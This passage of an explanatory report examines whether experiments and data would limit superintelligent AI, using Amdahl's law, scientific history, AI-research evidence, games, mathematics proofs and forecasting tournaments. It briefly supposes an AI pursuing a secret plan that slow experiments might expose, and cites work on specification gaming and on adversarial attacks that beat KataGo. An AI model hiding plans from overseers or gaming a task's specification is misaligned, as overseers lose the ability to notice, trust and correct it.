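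In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to explain the problem. The trip takes three hours, with two spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one spent choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip from 180 minutes to 72, which makes it 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle could make the trip more than 3 times faster. That hour is the bottleneck, the step that limits the overall speed however fast the other steps become.

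The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computers with many processors in 1967. If a fraction p of the total time goes on a step that becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

For the shopping trip, p is two thirds and s is 10. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). For a research project in which only the thinking gets faster, the law gives:

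| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |

Vaccine development shows how much waiting can limit the gain from faster thinking. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Still, earlier vaccines had often taken ten years. Amdahl's law treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but companies and governments reduced it by overlapping the stages of testing and by making millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

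### How thinking can reduce the waiting

Suppose a project needs n experiments, one after another, and each takes a time τ. Its total length is then

T = thinking time + n × τ.

Faster thinking reduces only the first term. Better thinking might also reduce n, and better instruments might reduce τ. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reduce both n and τ, so they think experiments would hold it back much less than the shopping trip suggests.

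Sometimes a researcher can avoid an experiment by using existing data or a simulation. Engineers have trained some robots' control programs entirely in simulation, for example. A researcher might also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run at the same time. If each quick test is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. This doesn't work if the tests share a flaw. For example, 25 studies in mice won't show what a drug does to a human liver if mice and people process the drug differently.

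Pooling samples can save even more. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A chemist who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. But the chemist could instead give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The chemist can test all ten on the same day, and the results give the digits of the contaminated sample's number, with 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. This cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 100, but no method could guarantee success with only nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

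People already think more before testing when tests are slow or expensive. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and fix them later, while the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest faster laboratory tools, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug an AI would test. This idea is much more speculative, and designing such a bacterium would probably take many experiments.

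### Einstein and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning that got ahead of observation is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, when astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. The Sun's gravity had bent the starlight by about the amount Einstein predicted. They think the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

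The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first proposed looking for the effect during an eclipse. His prediction then was half the correct size. A German expedition went to Crimea in 1914 to test it, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained the astronomers. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915 and corrected the prediction by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect. This is even better evidence for the power of thought than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. But it also shows the risk of relying on an untested prediction, since anyone who had trusted the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two.

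Einstein also needed more data than the story suggests, though other people had collected it. Mercury's unexplained drift is only about an eightieth of a degree per century. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found it in 1859 from observations going back to 1697, and he blamed an undiscovered planet, later called Vulcan. He had good reason to, since he had predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't.

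When a test is expensive, a designer can also prepare for either result. The GPS test satellite NTS-2, launched in 1977, had a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on. They still did the experiment, leaving the correction off for about 20 days. The clock gained roughly 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of the prediction, and they then switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares inaccurately describe the precaution as two clocks on GPS satellites, one with the correction and one without.

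Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people working on a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The share of the genome in the draft sequence rose from about 10% to about 90% between March 1999 and June 2000, earlier than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they say that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. Many more machines, and faster ones, made this rise possible, and competition from the company Celera gave researchers a reason to hurry.

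This supports the claim that people can shorten τ, but finishing in 13 years instead of 15 was a speed-up of only 1.15 times over a plan that already assumed methods would improve. The project also left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read, and researchers didn't publish a complete sequence until 2022. Sequencing is unusually easy to speed up because laboratories can work on thousands of fragments at once, whereas finding out how patients are doing after five years takes five years, however many laboratories take part.

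### What calculation cannot supply

Physicists often try to calculate a property instead of measuring it, but this can take a huge amount of computing. One example is a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED, among other things. In principle, physicists can calculate it from a single equation of quantum mechanics. But one unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and storing the exact solution on even a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

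Physicists therefore use approximations. If a common one takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer, it would take about two years for 10,000. Its answer is often wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000, and its answer for diamond is still off by about 8%. No established method guarantees an answer within 1% for every material.

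A more capable physicist might find a better approximation, and nobody knows how accurate one could be while remaining practical to compute. Missing information is a harder problem. A piece of silicon contains particular impurities and defects, and no calculation can reveal them unless someone has measured something that depends on them. Physicists simulate thousands of candidate materials, then make and measure the few most promising. As with the chemist's ten mixtures, this saves most of the laboratory work but not all of it. For an AI with a secret plan, each remaining experiment would take time and give people another chance to notice the plan.

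Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence adds to a task when something else is scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He lists five things that could be scarce or limiting:

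- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- data
- predictability, since some systems are chaotic or very complex
- permission and cooperation from people, including laws on clinical trials
- what physical laws allow

Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better with the same data, though they might get a larger particle accelerator built sooner. He expects such limits to hold back a capable AI severely at first but less over time, as it learns to get around them. It might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, but it could not escape the laws of physics.

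Amodei thinks important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He argues that a few people make a large share of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He also believes researchers could have made some of them years earlier. For example, he says biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

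Missing data mattered more in the history of CRISPR. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they were for. By 2005 biologists had sequenced enough viruses to recognise viral DNA between the repeats, and several proposed that these sequences were part of an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have lacked the evidence to work this out, but one in 2005 might have saved several years. That is still a large gain, but much less than the 25 years between the first observation and the gene-editing method.

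### A simulation in which every test takes a fixed time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to estimate how much an agent gains by choosing its experiments better. Each agent starts with some knowledge and tests ideas one at a time. There are 100 real ideas, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming others. Most scenarios also include 900 useless ideas.

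An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available ideas would help, its chance of picking a helpful one is

β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9, nine times as much. When half the ideas would help, the two agents pick a helpful one 55% and 95% of the time, so the abler agent progresses only 1.7 times faster. When hardly any would help, its advantage approaches nine. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every improvement they could find. Four of the scenarios show the pattern:

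| Scenario | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless ideas | 1 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital work | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital work with compulsory approvals | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical work | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Even a perfect agent, with a β of 1, needed 902 units of time for the physical work, roughly 95 times the 9.4 it needed for the digital work. But slow tests hardly changed the advantage of one agent over another. If a unit were a day, the ordinary agent would need 24 years for the physical work and the superintelligent one 2.7 years. Waiting for tests would give people more time to respond to an AI, but it would not help them keep up with it. The compulsory approvals did narrow the gap, because they delayed both agents by the same amount.

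Much of this follows from the assumptions. β can't exceed 1, so giving the ordinary agent a β of 0.1 means that no agent can choose more than ten times better. If people are much worse than that at choosing experiments, the possible advantage is larger. The 95-fold difference comes mostly from making each physical test 100 times slower. The agents also think instantly, so the simulation measures the value of better choices but not of faster thought. Each test settles only one idea, so an agent can't save time with combined tests like the chemist's.

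Luuk calls the fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment". He defends it by pointing out that a new method of testing needs testing too. It does, but a researcher only has to test the method once and can then use it many times. If the perfect agent spent one test of 100 units on an instrument that cut every later test to 10 units, it would finish the physical work in about 190 units instead of 902.

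### What has happened in AI research

AI research is a useful test case because AI systems already do much of the work. Its experiments are mostly training runs, which can last from seconds to months. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research overall. According to a Russian news report, ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's work. An index based on 92 tests of the company's models had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

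This resembles the shopping trip, with coding as the part that got faster, but the slow part was mostly human work rather than waiting for results. People still chose the research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs had failed. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, could do only about half the tasks in an internal test. A better model might take over more of this work, so the report is stronger evidence of weaknesses in current models than of a lasting bottleneck.

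The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in late November, when he credited recursive self-improvement for faster recent progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). AI may have begun to help more since October, but unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect.

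Anthropic has also found that finished work increases less than coding speed. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey, employees typically estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company thinks both figures are probably too high. Amdahl's law would predict a gap like this, though some of the extra code may have been less useful.

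Other evidence points more clearly to weaknesses in the models' own research ability. In the first half of 2026, AI agents were better at tuning existing machine-learning methods than at inventing new ones, and they were far from reliably beating human-designed methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies. It acknowledges that agents now make progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, but these are only part of AI research.

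Agents have done better where tests are quick. Anthropic gave some of them an unsolved safety problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and Business Standard reports that the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic had chosen small models for the experiment so that each training run took less than two hours. Claude Fable set a new record in a contest to train an image-recognition program as fast as possible, where a run takes seconds, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Earlier models had mostly just shortened the training schedule. But these problems also had clear scores, so it is hard to tell how much the quick tests helped.

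The best evidence of a bottleneck is for computing power, which limits how many training runs researchers can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that computing power could hold OpenAI back more as other obstacles shrink. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They were less willing to give up computing power than staff, which suggests that computing power may already be scarcer than labour. But these are opinions, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

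### How a minimum waiting time changes growth

Waiting also affects how explosively AI could improve itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. He illustrates it with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. They take two years to double the computers' speed. They can then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since

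2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate steps like this, it can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this very unlikely. AI could redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for a model's main training take months to develop, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

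Suppose that in Solomonoff's model no doubling of speed could take less than three months. The first four doublings would take 3 years and 9 months, as before. After that, speed would double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. The minimum wait would prevent infinite growth, but progress would remain extremely fast until the researchers ran out of improvements. Ord expects that to happen eventually. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to slow growth into an S-curve, though they don't know when.

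Other limits might stop runaway growth much sooner. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the effect of AI on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress. Ord warns that even steady growth could be dangerous if AI made research ten times faster, because society would have only a year to adapt to progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.

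## What games and mathematics show about the distance between humans and the best possible

In most kinds of work, nobody can measure how far humans are from the best possible performance, because nobody knows how good that would be. Board games and mathematics are easier to judge because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a proof is either right or wrong, and people have found the perfect answer to a few problems. Draughts, chess and Go also have no dice or hidden cards, so players don't lose through bad luck.

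### A game that one person played almost perfectly

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that draughts, or checkers, ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and dozens of computers worked on the problem almost continuously from 1989. They could skip most positions, because proving that a player can avoid losing takes only one safe reply to each move the opponent might make.

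Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost about seven games of draughts in 45 years of serious competition. He beat Schaeffer's program Chinook in London in 1992 but had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994, as IEEE Spectrum (2007) recounts. In the 1992 match Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so he made a losing mistake in two games out of 39. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Checkers Terminator* says that a player as good as Tinsley could at best draw with the program today, which is the result he got in most of his games against the 1992 version.

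Tinsley was therefore very close to the best possible play, if that means never losing. But a draw is the best possible result only against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and nobody knows how often a perfect player could have set traps that Tinsley would have missed. Expert knowledge of the game also had gaps. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters believed for 97 years that white always won from a certain position, until Chinook showed in less than a second that they were wrong.

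### How large a handicap a chess program can give

Nobody knows the result of perfect play in chess, so we need another way to measure how far humans are from it. One way is to give the program a handicap by starting it without one of its pieces. If the program still wins, the human's mistakes must have outweighed the missing piece. The best humans are therefore at least as far from perfect play as the largest handicap at which a program can still match them. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that when a computer first beat the world champion, in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. He gives today's figure as 2.4 pawns.

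Recent games against the program Leela Chess Zero provide a check. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run versions of it for handicap games, values a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. His *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes a match at the slow time limits of serious tournaments and compares it with fast (blitz) games. His *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also played Leela at several handicaps.

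| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 88% of 16 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 68% of 14 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 41% of 34 |

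Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight games, though several other grandmasters tried.

Kaufman estimates that at slow time limits, a player rated 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated 2600 at knight odds. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so they should win at knight odds. This fits Alexander's figure of 2.4 pawns, but only for slow games. In blitz, elite grandmasters lose to a program that starts a rook down, so they are at least 4 pawns short of the best possible play. Each player has about two hours for a 60-move game at the slow limits and five minutes in blitz, and Kaufman estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to a person. Leela itself played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, in up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

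Even with an extra rook, people had to play almost perfectly to win. The chess website Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with a strong program's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela also steers towards complicated positions, where people are likely to make mistakes. This skill is different from perfect play of the kind described in the draughts proof. Every move from a lost position loses against a perfect opponent, so a program that assumed perfect replies would have no basis for choosing between moves. Handicap games therefore partly measure how well a machine exploits human weaknesses.

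Chess probably has a ceiling not far above today's programs. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey points out that the best programs' ratings are levelling off somewhere above 3500, and suggests that intelligence in general may have a limit. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, ratings have to level off, because two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game. But 3500 is about 600 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, and Howey expects computers to stop well beyond the human level.

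### Go players who stopped improving, then started again

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and professionals had studied it for centuries before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning with the chance the program's choice would have given. Move quality stayed roughly flat for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves became better.

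Go professionals had not reached the ceiling by 2015, even though they had improved little in 65 years. People who learn from the same teachers and play one another can all have the same blind spots, so a long plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling in any field. The study has one weakness. It used a program to judge play, so players who copied a program's moves would score better even where those moves were wrong. But handicap games also suggest that humans had a lot of room to improve. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then perhaps the best player in the world, a two-stone start and still beat him.

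Go programs have blind spots too. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to recognise the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A superhuman program can therefore fall far short of the best possible play, and in unusual positions it can play worse than a person, although it took another program to find this weakness.

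### Three proofs of 2026

Until 2026, research mathematicians had no one stronger to measure themselves against. In May of that year, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of dots on a page can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Harder problems were solved that autumn.

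On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock with p hours. It says that, if p is large enough, finding numbers that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice is guaranteed to satisfy 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose answers are easy to check. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reported that human researchers had already got halfway to a proof.

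Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here represents information so that errors can be detected, and she said this one was neither of the two that researchers might have expected. She also found the paper almost unreadable without an AI's help, and thinks a more natural proof may exist.

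The theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method for many optimisation problems can guarantee a better approximation than a standard technique people had already invented. One of these problems is dividing a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible, and a method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best result. An AI far outperformed humans at finding the proof, but the proof showed that, on that assumption, humans' fast methods for these problems already had the best possible worst-case guarantees.

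In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which is about two ways of combining the numbers in a grid with n rows and n columns. Choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible choice. The total is called the permanent. The determinant is the same except that half of the products count as negative. Computers can find a determinant quickly, but since the 1970s researchers had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Lance Fortnow explains the result on the blog he shares with William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

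2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of n on the right keeps rising as the grid gets larger, so no fixed power, such as n¹⁰, will ever be enough.

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had laid out a long programme for proving this with algebraic geometry. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It adapts a theory by Volker Strassen and then uses two familiar techniques, one of which Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Much of the material had been available for years, but people had not found the combination that worked.

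The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. Up to one million, for example, the formula gives about 130 primes too many, while √x is 1,000. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. The ordinary-language version is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

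Nobody yet knows how new the ideas in this proof are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but thought at first glance that Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Many mathematicians had assumed the problem would need a new theory. If it didn't, they could get much further with existing mathematics than they thought.

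### Why old problems fell within months

A problem can stay open for decades because few people work on it. In October OpenAI solved part of another famous problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, there were too few skilled people to do the work, and AI can supply that labour in bulk.

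Breadth of knowledge also matters. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, told The Indian Express in *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians tend to know one field deeply, so they can all miss a technique from another. AI systems can also write proofs longer than any person could manage.

People might still have found the proofs without AI. On the day Alpöge announced his, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If the draft is correct, AI's advantage on this problem was mainly speed.

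People also contributed to some of the AI proofs. Two Microsoft researchers used AI agents to prove the KLS conjecture, a 1995 claim about the best way to cut a shape in many dimensions. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) reports that the agents failed when they worked alone with a similar amount of computing, and that the researchers themselves found the decisive step, which was to apply one of the results repeatedly.

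But OpenAI's October results came from an internal model that spent about three hours of computing on each problem it solved. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried it on about 4,000 problems and released 372 results. If the failed attempts took as long, the company used about 32 hours of computing for each success. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers later needed correcting or withdrawing, but even if only half the results held up, people would still be far slower than the best possible. It is less clear whether their ideas were also far less deep than the best possible, since the proofs mix new constructions with old tools.

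### Two problems with a known limit

The best possible performance is now known for one famous problem in computing, multiplying two n × n grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had brought it down to 2.3713. Gasarch writes on the blog Computational Complexity that Google DeepMind improved the figure slightly in August 2026, that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and that OpenAI proved in November that no method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can achieve a lower exponent.

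People had therefore covered 84% of the distance from 3 to 2.25 in about 55 years, and AI covered nearly all of the rest in a few months. For grids a million numbers wide, the last step would cut the work to about a fifth, if we ignore the huge overheads that make such methods useless in practice. A machine that works directly on bits might beat 2.25, because the proof doesn't cover such machines.

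The Busy Beaver numbers show a limit that is much further away. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computer with n internal states can take before stopping, excluding those that never stop. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but nobody has proved the value of BB(6). Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed in 2016 that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot determine BB(8000), and in October 2026 the latest in a series of AI-assisted improvements reduced 8,000 to 230. A mathematician of any intelligence would therefore need stronger axioms to prove the value of BB(230). Most of the values between BB(5) and BB(230) may be out of reach too, since the numbers soon become unimaginably large.

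Many important problems remain open, including whether P equals NP and the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the masses of particles. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach. Such predictions have a poor recent record. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, but it came three months after Claude's failed attempt.

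### Cheap practice and exact checking

Games and mathematics suit AI unusually well because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, and a proof checker can reject a faulty argument within minutes. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* argues that AI will beat humans at any task with clear enough criteria for success. Most jobs lack such criteria, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess. According to Understanding AI, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

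This is a good objection to predicting how quickly AI will improve elsewhere but, as Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten, a much weaker one to the evidence about how far people were from the best possible performance. Plentiful practice helped programs find better chess and Go moves than people had found, but those moves were already possible. In tic-tac-toe, which a careful child can play perfectly, a billion practice games would not help a program beat that child.

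People also had excellent practice conditions in chess, with exact results, centuries of recorded games and strong rewards for winning, but the best players are still at least 2.4 pawns from perfect play. People in jobs with poorer feedback, such as the parole officers on Shanteau's list, may be further from the best possible performance than chess champions. But practice in those jobs would be slow and expensive for an AI too, so people could stay far below the best possible performance for a long time without any AI overtaking them.

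## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the human ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither skill allows the easy practice and exact checking that helped AI in chess and mathematics, though forecasts are fairly easy to score once it is clear whether the event happened.

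Forecasts are most commonly scored by the squared error described earlier, known as the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a candidate an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's average score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is a poor measure of skill unless other people have answered the same questions.

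Metaculus therefore gives the same questions to people and to AI forecasting programs, or bots. Its main comparison is between a team of the ten best bots and ten professionals with strong records. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to whatever actually happened, and h is the probability that the professionals gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it 49%.

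### From a 20-point lead to a tie

The professionals have won every season so far, but their lead has almost gone:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where the professionals say 60% | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% | Yes |
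| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

In the spring of 2025, Metaculus found that every professional beat every bot. The bots had two hours for each question, while the professionals had two days and could discuss one another's forecasts. The gap may have grown since 2024 because the tournament added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly, and because the professionals learned to work together.

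A year later the teams were nearly level. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions both teams answered in spring 2026, but that the bots often won by larger margins. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals' lead over the following four months at 0.26 points per question, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

The best individual people still outperformed the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Combining bots helps only when the bots are good. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

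A single season can't reveal a small lead in either direction. The spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. To cut that to 1 point, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions, or more than four years of tournaments at the present rate.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which is open to anyone and had hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten.

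The result is weaker evidence than the matches against the professionals. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Only two of the top ten people in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Many entrants also answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank easier to get. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but also 37th out of the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

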